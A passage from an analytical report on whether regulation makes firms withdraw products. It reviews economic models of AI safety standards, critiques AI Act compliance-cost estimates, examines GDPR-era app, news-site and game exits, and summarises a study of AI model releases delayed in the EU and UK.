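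A subsidy of slightly more than €50,000 would keep the model maker in the market, and Tsoy suggests that taxes on the firms involved could fund part of it. Subsidies can also raise safety where no standard applies, depending on who receives them. If the agencies already do some safety work, subsidizing that work increases total safety, whereas a modest subsidy to the model maker would mostly replace work the agencies were going to do. If the agencies do none, the subsidy has to go to the model maker to raise safety. Higher fines for accidents also increase safety spending, but they reduce profits and so bring firms closer to leaving the market.

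In this model, moving existing liability from the agencies to the model maker changes neither safety nor profits, because the model maker recovers the cost through higher fees. Adding new liability increases safety spending if training can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, the added cost shrinks the market and can reduce safety spending.

A standard can also be too strict without driving anyone out. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which developers can skip precautions to go faster, at the risk of a disaster that wipes out their gains. If skipping precautions makes them 1.5 times as fast, punishing it helps when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. At lower risks, punishment reduces the developers' combined gains. Han and colleagues therefore propose punishing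 only developers who break a voluntary safety promise. But the model counts only the developers' losses, and a 30% risk of disaster would look much less acceptable if harm to others were counted too.

### What users do after exit

The weakest assumption in these models concerns what happens once a product is gone. In Shavell's, the harm stops. Laufer and colleagues give both firms zero profit and do not follow the users any further. Tsoy's agencies go back to working without AI. In practice, some users will turn to another product, and withdrawal reduces harm only if

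share of use that moves to a substitute × danger of the substitute relative to the original < 1

If the substitute is three times as dangerous, withdrawal increases harm as soon as more than a third of use moves to it.

Tsoy briefly considers one substitute, an open-weight model, which firms can download and run themselves. Total safety investment is generally lower when firms use one, because they no longer benefit from the model maker's safety training. A strict upstream standard could therefore backfire, as weak standards can. If it drove out the model maker and did not cover the open-weight model, the product could end up less safe than with no standard.

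Safety improvements can also affect how much people use a product, which is Shavell's activity level. In an appendix, Tsoy adds consumer harm to the formal model and finds that more safety spending is not always better for consumers. Firms use a safer AI model more because its accidents cost them less, and the harm that training can't remove grows with use.

Laufer et al. and Tsoy also assume that the regulator can measure safety and enforce the standard perfectly. Firms in their models always know whether they comply, so neither model can produce the delays that uncertainty causes for a single firm. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. Strict liability would also handle those poorly, because a start-up with €1 million in assets cannot pay for €1 billion of harm.

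None of these papers tests its predictions on real firms. Laufer and colleagues solved 49,686 versions of their game by computer, which shows that backfiring doesn't depend on one particular set of numbers, but they don't show that any model maker has behaved this way. Tsoy bases the link between training data and accidents on research into how models improve with more data, but does not estimate how strict a standard must be to cause exit. Shavell notes that courts already apply strict liability to unusually dangerous activities and to owners of wild animals, as the theory would recommend, but this does not show whether firms withdraw.

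A direct test of backfiring would compare model makers' safety spending before and after a standard took effect only for their business customers. The AI Act's high-risk duties will not allow a clean test, because model makers already have duties of their own.

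## What compliance-cost estimates say about withdrawal

Many of the published figures for the cost of complying with the AI Act trace back to one study. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated that keeping an average high-risk AI system compliant would cost €29,277 a year. The European Commission ordered the study from CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone.

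The estimates used the Standard Cost Model, which most EU governments use to predict the burden of new rules. The analyst lists the tasks a rule creates, estimates how many hours a normally efficient firm needs for each, multiplies the hours by a wage, and adds the cost of anything the firm has to buy. The analyst then subtracts the cost of work firms would do anyway and multiplies the remainder by the number of products covered.

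### What the €29,277 pays for

The study priced five requirements from a Commission white paper of 2020, because the Act itself did not exist yet.

| Requirement | Hours of work | Labour at €32 an hour | Extra staff and purchases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 86 | €2,763 | – | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | 37 | €1,190 | €3,200 | €4,390 |
| Providing information | 113 | €3,627 | – | €3,627 |
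| Human oversight | 27 | €864 | €6,900 | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 79 | €2,533 | €8,200 | €10,733 |
| All five | 343 | €10,977 | €18,300 | €29,277 |

The largest costs are a fifth of a data scientist's working year (€12,800) and security testing (€5,000). The team estimated the hours itself and discussed them with businesses at a workshop. At another workshop, most of the experts said €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. Doubling the wage would raise the total to about €40,000.

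It is not entirely clear how often a firm pays the €29,277. Renda and colleagues call it an annual cost, but they also describe it as 17% of the €170,000 that a firm spends once to develop an average system. To estimate the cost to the whole economy, they multiply the €29,277 by the number of systems developed that year, leaving out older ones.

The deduction for existing good practice lowers the 2025 figure by 36%, to €18,629. This deduction is mostly assumption, because nobody counted how many firms already kept the records or ran the tests. The team ranked industries by how much data they use, then assumed that the best-prepared industry could avoid half the cost and that the others would gradually catch up by 2025.

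### Certification and quality management

A firm would also have to prove that it complied. The study assumed that a notified body, an outside organisation authorised to inspect products, would certify each system. Examining a single product would cost €16,800 to €23,000, mostly in inspectors' fees. A firm could instead set up a quality management system (documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products) and have the inspectors audit that.

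For a firm with 100 employees and no such system, setting one up and certifying a first product would cost €193,000 to €330,050. Upkeep would cost another €71,400 a year, mainly for one full-time employee. A firm that only had to upgrade an existing system would pay €117,750 to €174,800. The original table has the column headings for these two cases swapped. It also lists €71,400 a year in upkeep for the upgrading firm, although according to the text such a firm already pays for the employee. Without that salary, its only added yearly cost would be the €9,000 audit.

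These figures rest on little evidence. They come from one expert at Philips, who described a small company launching a medical device. Six of the eleven workshop participants who answered a survey thought they were the most realistic estimates.

Small firms pay more per employee because much of the cost is fixed. By the study's formula, a firm with ten employees would pay €177,000 to €252,000 in the first year, or at least €17,000 per employee. A firm with 100 employees would pay €264,000 to €401,000, or at most about €4,000 per employee. The Act allows small firms simpler documentation and a quality system suited to their size, so the real difference may be smaller.

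### How €2.4 billion became €31 billion

In July 2021, *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021), written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, put the cost to the European economy much higher, at €31 billion over five years, and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%. The Commission called the estimate "flawed", Tech Monitor reported, but the Center stood by it.

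The think tank CEPS recognised the numbers as its own and replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had probably applied the 17% cost to all AI spending in Europe, though the main duties cover only high-risk systems. The yearly projections in the original study support this. For 2021 to 2025, they add up to the following totals for the five requirements.

| AI systems covered | Discount for existing practice | Market growth | EU cost, 2021–2025 |
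|---|---|---|---|
| All | No | High | €31.3 billion |
| All | Yes | High | €24.2 billion |
| 10% | No | High | €3.1 billion |
| 10% | Yes | High | €2.4 billion |
| 10% | Yes | Low | €1.0 billion |

Nearly all of the gap comes from the share of systems covered. The 10% is an assumption, but the Commission expected between 5% and 15%, and nobody proposed treating every chatbot and film recommendation as high-risk. Mueller's own report classed about 35% of the economy, by value, as high-risk. Applying that share would have reduced the €31 billion to €11 billion. Even 35% is probably too high, as CEPS pointed out, because the Act covers only particular uses within a sector. In education, for example, it covers systems that assess students or decide who is admitted.

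CEPS's objection to Mueller's estimate that a small business could pay up to €400,000 was weaker, because its own study contains nearly the same figure. The study adds the highest set-up cost to a year's upkeep and gives €401,450 as the upper estimate for a 100-person firm's first year, the worst case, in which the firm starts with no quality system. CEPS had said that its study gave different figures and that Mueller had probably just added those two costs together.

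The two sides also disagreed about whether to count the cost of quality management systems. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Mueller said his figure included it. He must have meant the €400,000, because the €31 billion can be reproduced without that cost. Commission staff said they had left it out because most AI companies already had such systems, and that counting it would be "misleading". But according to a study the Commission itself ordered, a company that already has such a system still pays at least €117,750 to upgrade it and certify a product.

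The low total also leaves out the cost of the quality systems that firms may need for certification. The estimate that certification would raise the €2.4 billion to €4.4 billion assumes that every firm chooses a cheaper option, the inspection of single products. The experts whom Renda and colleagues interviewed doubted that this option would exist. Notified bodies rarely inspected software that way, because they lacked the expertise and feared being held responsible for a defect they had missed. If they refuse, firms will need the more expensive quality system.

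### Newer estimates

The Commission's official 2021 estimate was lower than its contractors'. According to a March 2026 European Parliament briefing, the Commission put the maximum compliance cost and administrative burden for companies at €10,000, and acknowledged in 2025 that several of its estimates might be too low. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the amending law passed in 2026, attributes a burden "heavier than expected" to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities.

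That amendment began as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) projected savings of roughly €297 million to €433 million, without giving a period. The parliamentary briefing gives up to €429.5 million a year and breaks it down:

- €222.75 million from no longer requiring firms to make sure their staff understand AI
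- €68 million to €204 million from starting the high-risk duties later
- €2.5 million from extending small firms' privileges to somewhat larger ones

Little of this bears on withdrawal. More than half comes from a staff-training duty that applied to both firms that used AI and firms that sold it, and few firms would withdraw a product to avoid training staff. The second item postpones costs but doesn't make any product cheaper to redesign. The better-known figure of €5 billion by 2029, from the European Commission's *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025), also covers changes to data and cybersecurity law. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, saying the changes were technical. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* criticises the savings estimates for the wider package as simplistic and one-sided, and warns that several amendments could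 add to legal uncertainty.

The most recent estimate per system comes from a Korean news article, *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026), which summarises an American opinion piece that attributes the estimate to the Commission. In April 2026, the Commission reportedly put the additional cost at €23,850 to €40,400 for some high-risk systems that already had to meet product-safety and quality rules. This includes working out which duties apply and adapting existing quality procedures. The estimate is far below the 2021 range for a firm upgrading its quality system, though the two may not cover the same work.

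Old estimates are also repeated as if they were new. The same article attributes an estimate of €29,300 per system per year to a technology magazine, but this is almost certainly the 2021 figure, rounded. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE, writing in The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, says that complying with the AI Act costs €3.3 billion a year. In the 2021 study, €3.3 billion is the upper estimate of the global cost in 2025. If DIGITALEUROPE took its figure from there, it has presented a forecast for the whole world as Europe's current cost.

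### How much a product must earn

The 2021 figures allow a rough estimate of how much a product must earn in Europe, after running costs, to recover the cost of compliance, again over four years.

The small provider in the table has 50 employees, one high-risk system and no quality management system. The large provider has ten high-risk systems and only needs to upgrade the quality management system it already has, so it spreads the cost of the upgrade over all ten. Both pay the full €29,277 every year.

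| Cost per AI system | Small provider | Large provider |
|---|---|---|
| Quality system and certification, paid once | €144,000–247,000 | €23,000–51,000 |
| Upkeep of quality system, per year | €71,400 | €7,140 |
| Five requirements, per year | €29,277 | €29,277 |
| **Revenue needed per year** | **€137,000–162,000** | **€42,000–49,000** |

The small provider's product has to earn more than three times as much. If the product has not been built, it must also recover the €170,000 development cost, which raises the threshold to between €179,000 and €205,000 a year. If the €29,277 is really a one-time cost, every threshold falls by about €22,000.

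The large provider's figures are probably too low, because the study estimated the cost of quality systems only for firms with up to 100 employees. If the shared costs were ten times higher, the provider's threshold would rise to between €130,000 and €144,000 per product, which is still trivial for a company with millions of European customers.

On these numbers, small firms with a single specialised product might well withdraw, while large firms would hardly ever have a reason to. The cost of paperwork and testing is therefore a poor explanation for why a company the size of Apple or Meta holds a feature back, and the threat of a fine is a better one. Four years of compliance would cost the large provider at most about €197,000 per system. A company with €100 billion in turnover faces a maximum fine of €3 billion, and even a 1-in-15,000 chance of that fine has an expected cost of €200,000.

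The small provider, by contrast, might be tempted to ignore the rules, because four years of compliance would cost it at least €547,000, while the maximum fine for a company with €10 million in turnover is €300,000.

None of this applies to the largest AI models. The 2021 method makes compliance costs proportional to development spending, so a model that cost €100 million to develop would count as 588 average systems and need €17 million a year for compliance. Much of that cost would not be real, since a developer does not have to document the same model 588 times. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) more sensibly estimates the cost of the duties that a draft of the Act set for general-purpose models, and compares it with the total investment in building one.

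### What the estimates leave out

The most important omission from the 2021 study's estimate is the cost of redesigning a product to comply. In the table for robustness and accuracy, the entry for changing internal processes reads "Possible redesign of the business model to ensure reproducibility?", with no amount beside it. The study also leaves open whether human oversight would require firms to redesign their systems. The €29,277 therefore covers documents, tests and supervision for a product that already more or less complies. The study gives no figure for collecting new data and retraining a model, and it does not count the customers a firm may lose if the redesigned product works less well.

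Renda and colleagues left the cost of external legal advice out of their estimates because it varies so much between firms. They found hourly rates of €250 to €1,600, so 100 hours would cost between €25,000 and €160,000. The upper figure is nearly as much as the small provider's product has to earn in a year. The companies they consulted expected to need lawyers for every part of compliance, partly because the definitions were complicated and there was no established practice to follow, so legal uncertainty would raise their costs even if it never led to a fine.

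The study also notes that waiting for certification costs firms money, but doesn't estimate how much. A feature earning €4 million a year would lose €2 million in revenue during a six-month wait, about ten times what the large provider would spend on four years of compliance. Waits could be longest in the first years, when many firms would be applying to few qualified inspectors.

The study treats withdrawal only as a saving. Some of the companies interviewed said they might avoid making regulated AI systems, and the US Chamber of Commerce had warned the Commission that small firms would do so or launch abroad. The study notes that this would lower the total cost of compliance. The arithmetic is correct, because a firm that leaves the market spends nothing on documents or tests. If half the high-risk systems expected in 2025 had been withdrawn, the estimated cost for that year would have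 fallen from €726 million to €363 million, and if all of them had been withdrawn, it would have fallen to zero.

Mueller's total has the same gap. According to ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), a summary of the report, the total excludes discouraged investment and entrepreneurs who leave Europe. The predicted 20% fall in investment does not show which products firms would withdraw. A cost equal to 17% of spending also does not mean that spending will fall by about that much, because firms might raise their prices or accept lower profits, and they would keep products that earn well.

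### Comparing forecasts with what firms spent

The AI Act's high-risk duties have not started, so it is too early to check these forecasts against firms' accounts. The GDPR offers a comparison because analysts estimated its cost before and after it took effect. In 2013 Christensen and colleagues predicted that it would cost an average small or medium-sized firm €3,000 to €7,200 a year. They also simulated its effect on business creation and expected the number of firms to fall most in sectors where fixed costs rose most.

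Later surveys, which Renda and colleagues list beside that forecast, differ widely. In a 2018 survey, nine out of ten smaller firms reported spending €5,000, which fits the forecast. In a 2020 survey by DataGrail, a company that sells privacy software, 74% of small and medium-sized firms had spent more than $100,000. The forecast was for a yearly cost, while the surveys measured spending to date or on preparation, but that can't explain such a large difference between the surveys. They probably reached very different kinds of firm, and DataGrail benefits if compliance looks expensive.

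Researchers can estimate compliance costs from how firms behave rather than from what firms say they spent. A study by Demirer and colleagues, described by MIT Sloan, measured how much data companies collected and analysed before and after the GDPR. Both amounts fell significantly, which suggested that the law had raised the average cost of data by 20%. Such an estimate can include costs that a list of compliance tasks would miss, such as caution about unclear rules, because these also affect how firms behave.

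## What studies of the GDPR found about apps and websites that left

The GDPR, which has since delayed several AI models in Europe, took effect in May 2018. In the largest count of apps and websites that disappeared around that date, Janßen and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019 and concluded that the law had driven out about a third of those available.

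### A million apps disappear

No public catalogue of the store existed, so the team built one. They started from a partial list, looked up each app and added every "similar app" that Google suggested, until the only new suggestions were new releases. They then checked every app once a quarter and treated it as gone after the last quarter in which they saw it.

The store grew to 2.8 million apps by the end of 2017, then lost almost a million of them (32%) during 2018. AppBrain, an independent tracker, recorded a fall of 31%. About 100,000 apps left each quarter until late 2017, but 600,000 left in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. Over the year around that date, 1.4 million apps left, roughly 1.1 million more than usual.

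Most users would hardly have noticed the departures, because the apps that left accounted for only 3.3% of usage on average. Janßen and colleagues could not see how long people spent in an app, so they estimated usage from the number of new user ratings. Such a low share is what one would expect if much of the compliance cost was fixed.

Other patterns suggested that the law contributed to the exits. Of the apps that asked for at least one sensitive permission, such as access to contacts or location, 29.7% left within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of the rest. The apps that left had received fewer updates beforehand. Apps that sold extras to their users, and so depended less on personal data for income, were more likely to stay.

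The GDPR's effect is difficult to measure because it is hard to find apps that the law did not affect. Janßen and colleagues compared developers in the EU, who lost 42.1% of their apps in the following year, with developers in Israel, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and Taiwan, who lost between 37.7% and 50%. They concluded that the law's effects had spread so widely that no region was unaffected. But the figures would look the same if something other than the GDPR had removed the apps. The apps also disappeared from the American store and several others, although a developer in India who feared a European fine could have left only the European stores and kept the customers at home.

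### The dispute over Google's purge

Kollnig and Binns (2022), Oxford computer scientists who study tracking in apps, argue in *Response* that Google was the main cause of apps leaving its store. Google charged developers a single $25 fee, after which an app could stay in the store forever, and in ten years it had never cleared out old apps on a large scale. Many were near-copies of popular apps with extra advertising trackers added. From 2017, Google improved its automated review and began acting against apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy.

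Apple charges developers $99 a year, so abandoned apps continually drop out of its store. If the GDPR had made a third of apps unviable, Apple's store should have lost many too. The number of apps in the store did not change between the first and second quarters of 2018, then fell from 2.03 million to 1.96 million in the third, continuing a decline that had begun in 2016.

The timing also fits poorly with the GDPR as the cause. According to AppBrain figures that Kollnig and Binns cite, the fall on Google's store began on 29 March 2018, when 116,654 apps vanished in one day. Another half a million had gone by the end of April. The total then held steady until 19 May, six days before the GDPR applied, and fell by a further 750,000 by October. Nearly half of the loss therefore came too early for Janßen and colleagues' model, in which developers have no reason to remove an existing app before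 the rule takes effect. Thousands of separate developers are also unlikely to have chosen the same day in March. Janßen and colleagues checked the store only once a quarter, so they could not see this sequence.

Kollnig and Binns are less convincing about what Google did. They rely heavily on a new minimum technical standard for apps, but one of their own references dates it to late 2018, months after the spring losses. Google announced its action on privacy policies in February 2017, and they infer from the fall in the number of apps in 2018 that it carried this out that year. Apple's store is an imperfect comparison because it had fewer neglected apps that a new law could drive out. Their point that Europe supplied less than 18% of Google Play's revenue is also weak evidence, since even a small cost can lead a developer to withdraw an app that earns almost nothing.

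Still, the patterns that seemed to point to the GDPR could equally have come from Google clearing out its store, since it would also have removed little-used, rarely updated apps that asked for sensitive data. Janßen and colleagues noted that Google had taken down more than 700,000 apps in 2017, but they dismissed its policy changes as too early or too late to explain the spike. Only Google's removal records for 2018 could show how many apps it removed and how many their developers withdrew.

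It is well established that about a million apps disappeared, but not that the GDPR caused this. Some of the apps lost after 19 May were probably withdrawn because of the law, and Kollnig and Binns accept that it may have made some apps unviable. Janßen and colleagues do not seem to have published a response. In January 2026, co-author Kesler's website still listed the study as a working paper, with no journal version.

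### What developers said they did

Janßen and colleagues also surveyed app developers in Germany in October 2019 and received about 650 usable answers. About one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and about one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had already developed.

About one in seven developers (13.7%) had taken an app down temporarily, and 6.5% had deleted at least one for good. Temporary removal was about twice as common, presumably because many developers needed time to adapt their apps before putting them back.

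A permanent deletion rate of 6.5% is hard to reconcile with the loss of 42.1% of EU developers' apps, even though the two figures measure different things. The survey probably understates withdrawal, because it mostly reached developers still in business. It also relied on what they remembered more than a year later. But if the GDPR had been the main reason so many apps disappeared, more of these developers should have reported deleting something.

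About 62% of these developers collected no personal data, so they had little to fix, and 39% made apps as a hobby. The most common complaint was administrative work, which 86% mentioned, and 37% said they did not know the law's details well enough. Even so, 61% thought the GDPR was an effective way to improve data protection.

### Apps that nobody launched

The number of new apps fell too, by 47.2% after the GDPR took effect. Janßen and colleagues saw only 44% of apps in the quarter of their release, so recent quarters would have seemed to have fewer new apps simply because the team had had less time to find them. To correct for this, they compared each quarter's new apps after the same length of time.

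This finding is better supported than the one about exits, because new releases also fell by half in Apple's store, which a purge by Google could not have affected. But the law may not explain the whole decline. Releases averaged about 200,000 a quarter in each store until mid-2017 and then started to fall, though developers hardly mentioned the GDPR on their forums before 2018. Something else, such as a crowded market, may already have been discouraging them.

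The apps that were never released matter more than those that left, because some of them would have become popular. The number of new apps reaching 10,000 installations within a given time fell by 43.7%, and the number reaching 100,000 fell by 40%. Both falls are nearly as large as the fall in releases, which suggests that developers are poor at predicting which apps will succeed. If they could predict success, a costly rule would stop only the apps that few people wanted.

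To value the loss, Janßen and colleagues estimated how readily users replace one app with another, then simulated removing a random 47.2% of the apps that were in the store before the GDPR. Averaged over 500 random draws, consumer surplus, the benefit users get beyond what they pay, fell by 32%. This is a forecast for the distant future, when every app from before the law has been replaced, and it assumes that the law caused the entire fall in releases.

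The estimated loss also depends on assumptions about the missing apps. It is 17.5% if developers can predict success slightly, as the installation figures imply, and about 13% if apps are much closer substitutes than the team estimated. Having fewer apps could even be efficient, since every app costs money to build and many do much the same thing. The team calculated that the store had too many apps before the GDPR if users' true surplus was less than 28% of the estimate.

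Janßen and colleagues valued the loss at $28.74 per user per year in their main estimate. From other research, they estimated that the fall in apps' requests for sensitive data was worth only $1.13 to $11.25. The dollar value of the loss is shaky because it relies on an estimate of how users respond to prices, and the team had little confidence in that estimate. Under the less pessimistic assumptions, the loss would be about $16 or $12, not far above the top of the range for privacy.

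### News sites that blocked Europe

For websites, there is less doubt about who made the decision, because many displayed a reason for blocking visitors. In *A Bestiary of Blocking*, Afroz, Javed and colleagues (2018) repeated a test of 7,081 popular sites that they had run from London, Sofia and Frankfurt for an earlier project. In the repeat, run after 25 May 2018, 74 sites that had previously loaded in all three cities failed in all three. Forty-seven explicitly cited a reason, such as the GDPR or "legal reasons", and Afroz and colleagues describe all 47 as local news sites. The other 27 mostly returned vague errors that could have had other causes.

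Blocking European visitors was rare on the web as a whole but common among American newspapers. South (2018) reported in *More than 1,000 U.S. news sites are still unavailable in Europe* that about a third of the 100 largest papers had done so, including the *Chicago Tribune* and the *New York Daily News*. Joseph O'Connor, an amateur archivist, started the longest list of blocked sites after he couldn't open local coverage of a shooting at a Maryland newspaper. TechRadar's *Over 1,000 US news sites still unavailable in EU following GDPR* gives his total as 1,071 sites, most of them American.

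Later counts are less complete. A year after the law took effect, the review site Top10VPN found that 42% of US news sites still blocked Europeans and another 9% offered them a limited service, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Over 40 per cent of US news sites are still blocked* (2019). Poynter (2021) reported that by October 2021 nine of the ten largest US newspapers were open to European readers, all except Long Island's *Newsday*.

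| Date | Source | Sites examined | Blocked in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon after 25 May 2018 | Afroz and colleagues | 7,081 popular sites of all kinds | 47 with an explanation, 27 more unavailable |
| August 2018 | South | 100 largest US newspapers | About a third |
| August 2018 | O'Connor, in TechRadar | News sites, total unknown | 1,071 |
| May 2019 | Top10VPN, in Mobile Marketing Magazine | US news sites | 42%, plus 9% limited |
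| October 2021 | Poynter | 10 largest US newspapers | 1 |

These counts cover different groups of sites, so the rise from a third to 42% does not mean that blocking increased. Top10VPN also reviews software for getting round such blocks, which gave it a commercial reason to publicise them. The largest newspapers have clearly returned, but nobody appears to have rechecked O'Connor's list to see how many of the small ones did.

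Small papers had the least reason to return, because their advertisers want local customers and a reader in Madrid brings in almost no revenue. Lee Enterprises, which owns local papers across the US, called its European traffic "de minimis" and had no plans to comply, Fortune (2018) reported. But about three months later, it was presenting its block as a temporary measure while it studied the law, according to Gateway Journalism Review. The *Los Angeles Times*, which had a new owner and was reopening its bureau in western Europe, was preparing to return.

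Gannett, the owner of *USA Today*, set up a privacy team, appointed an outside data protection officer and gave European readers a way to request their data. It told Poynter that complying with the GDPR also met most of the requirements of other privacy laws, including California's. An employee of another publisher said his company was working to comply even though it did not believe the GDPR applied to a firm with no European subsidiary.

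### Games and small services

For some online games, the problem was the cost of changing them to comply. The old system that connected players in *Super Monday Night Combat*, released in 2012, did not meet the GDPR's requirements. Its maker, Uber Entertainment, told Polygon that it would have to rewrite large parts of that system or move the game to another one. According to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Super Monday Night Combat shutting down due to GDPR*, the game was barely covering its monthly server costs, and either option would have exceeded its budget. The game closed worldwide. MMOBomb's *Another GDPR Casualty* adds that it hadn't had more than 100 players at once on Steam, the main PC games store, since June 2016.

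*Loadout*, a free shooting game, also closed everywhere. Its developer lacked the resources to overhaul it, and so many of its players were in the EU that the game could not continue without them, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *GDPR spells closure for free-to-play shooter Loadout*. The publisher of *Ragnarok Online* instead blocked most of Europe and kept its games running elsewhere. The block began on the day the GDPR began to apply, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *WarpPortal blocks access to game catalogue in Europe*, although the publisher mentioned only a change in "service policy". A large European audience can lead a firm that lacks the resources to redesign its product to close it everywhere.

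The GDPR may have only hastened the closure of some of these products. A game with fewer than 100 players, for example, was unlikely to last much longer. Brent Ozar, the owner of a small American firm that teaches database management, wrote about the law in a blog post, *GDPR* (2017). One reader remarked that many organisations were using the deadline to get rid of neglected products, and Ozar agreed.

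Ozar had just stopped selling his own courses to the EU, which supplied 5% of the firm's revenue. Students often emailed him details of their databases without being asked, and copies ended up on laptops, phones and mail servers. If a student asked him to delete everything, he would have to find and delete every copy and keep proof that he had. He thought this would take almost a full-time employee. European sales tax and Brexit added to the work, so the GDPR was not his only reason for stopping.

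His firm redesigned its data handling anyway. By May 2018 it had stopped collecting a lot of information it did not need, and it let customers anywhere in the world request deletion. Uncertainty kept the firm out of Europe, and Ozar wanted clearer standards and better tools from his suppliers before returning. He hoped to reopen in late 2020, but the EU's highest court struck down Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending personal data to the US. The firm was selling worldwide again by March 2021, more than three years after it had left.

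Instapaper, an app for saving web articles to read later, was away for a much shorter time. It suspended its European service the day before the GDPR began to apply. It came back just over two months later with a revised privacy policy, according to MacRumors' *Instapaper Relaunches Premium Subscription at $2.99/Month* (2018). The delay was probably avoidable, since firms had had almost two years to prepare, as MacRumors (2018) pointed out.

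### Sites that stayed and changed

Far more websites stayed than left, and most of those that stayed changed at least their privacy policies or notices. *We Value Your Privacy … Now Take Some Cookies* (2018) examined 6,579 of the most popular websites in the 28 countries then in the EU. Of the sites that already had a privacy policy, 72.6% updated it close to the deadline. By then, 84.5% of all the sites had one, and 62.1% showed visitors a notice about cookies, the small files sites use to recognise people. A notice may satisfy part of the law, but it does not by itself reduce the data a site collects.

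Some American publishers kept serving Europeans. *USA Today* showed them ads that did not depend on their personal data, and the *Washington Post* sold them an ad-free version, according to Digiday's *US sites continue to block European visitors post-GDPR*. HackerNoon reported that *USA Today* called its stripped-down site the "European Union Experience" and told readers that it did not track them. Topix, another American site, withdrew only its news and forum pages. These publishers faced the same law as the papers that blocked Europe, so blocking was a commercial choice and not the only lawful option.

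Cutting trackers is the redesign that most directly serves the GDPR's purpose. A third-party tracker is code from an outside company that follows people across sites or apps and builds a profile of each person. Janßen and colleagues cite Sørensen and Kosta (2019), who found fewer outside companies on the websites that the law affected. Two other teams, Batikas and colleagues and Johnson and colleagues, found that the same drop was temporary and that the market for web technology became more concentrated. A website can reduce its legal risk by dropping a supplier and keep operating, so some of the withdrawal may have affected small tracking companies instead of the sites that used them.

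### What the departures did for privacy

A site that blocks European visitors stops collecting their data, but blocking them doesn't help its readers at home. *USA Today*'s European site protected European readers and still gave them the news. Ozar's changes also benefited his American customers.

The apps that left had so few users that their exit did little to reduce data collection. But new apps became less intrusive. About 50% of those released before the GDPR asked for at least one sensitive permission, compared with about 44% of those released afterwards. Part of that decline would probably have happened anyway. When Janßen and colleagues accounted for the existing trend, their estimate of the GDPR's effect shrank from 6.5 percentage points to 2.3. Weighted by usage, the share of all available apps that asked for such permissions fell from 75% to 71%.

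Permissions show what data an app can read on a phone, but not which companies receive it. In *Before and after GDPR*, Kollnig, Binns and colleagues (2021) looked for those companies by searching the code of nearly two million Android apps for the web addresses of known trackers. They compared 958,270 apps collected in 2017 with 1,000,750 collected in early 2020, all from the British store, where EU law still applied at the time. Only 33.9% of the earlier apps were still available, yet tracking had hardly changed. The typical app contained addresses belonging to five tracking companies in both years, and the share of apps with no tracker fell from 11.6% to 8.6%.

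This comparison can't isolate the effect of the GDPR, since tracking might have grown faster without it. Finding a tracker's address in an app's code also doesn't prove that the app sends data to that tracker. But the store clearly did not have fewer trackers after some apps left and others joined. In related work, members of the same group found that most apps used third-party tracking and that few obtained the consent the law requires.

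Many developers appear to have accepted the risk of a fine rather than withdraw or redesign their apps. That risk was small for most of them. According to a tracker that Janßen and colleagues cite, European authorities had issued 1,054 GDPR fines across all industries by April 2022, almost four years after the law took effect.

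## How often AI models reached the EU and UK late

Most of the apps and websites that left Europe in 2018 had few European users. The largest AI developers have far more to lose there, but they have sometimes held models back too. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. GovAI found that 11% of them reached the EU later than the US or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK.

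### How the researchers counted

The two percentages combine delays with withdrawals, although a delay of a few weeks matters much less to users than a model that is never released.

The researchers apparently counted each market separately, because 11% of 375 releases is about 41 and 7% is about 27, which add up to the study's 68 cases. If so, a model that was late in both markets was counted twice, and as few as 41 different models could have been late.

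| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Late or missing releases, all four companies | 11% (about 41) | 7% (about 27) |
| Late or missing releases, Meta only | About 26% | About 15% |
| Longest wait for the top-ranked model | 71 days (Claude 3 Opus, web app only) | None |
| Late or missing public releases, January to May 2026 | 0 | 0 |

In this count, a minor model has the same weight as a company's flagship. Europeans had to wait for the best model available in only one case, the Claude 3 Opus web app. The researchers identified the best model using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

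How much users lose from such a wait depends on how fast AI is improving. According to Epoch AI, the research group that runs the index, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, it rises almost three points in 71 days, slightly more than the gap between Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 in spring 2025. But Claude 3 Opus came out before reasoning models, and models without reasoning have improved by only about six points a year, or about one point in 71 days.

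The dataset covers models but not the features that firms build with them. If a phone maker leaves an AI assistant out of its European phones because of the DMA, the underlying model may still be on sale in Europe, so the dataset would miss the omission. The four companies are also among those best able to pay for lawyers and redesigns. Smaller developers could withdraw more often because fixed compliance costs matter more to them.

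### Why the models were late

The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. Nine others seemed to have mainly non-regulatory causes, and the remaining three were in neither group.

These judgements rest on public sources, including companies' own explanations. The work has not had formal peer review, although GovAI says its technical reports receive extensive feedback. But even if the researchers had wrongly blamed regulation in a third of the 56 cases, it would still be the main cause of more than half of the 68.

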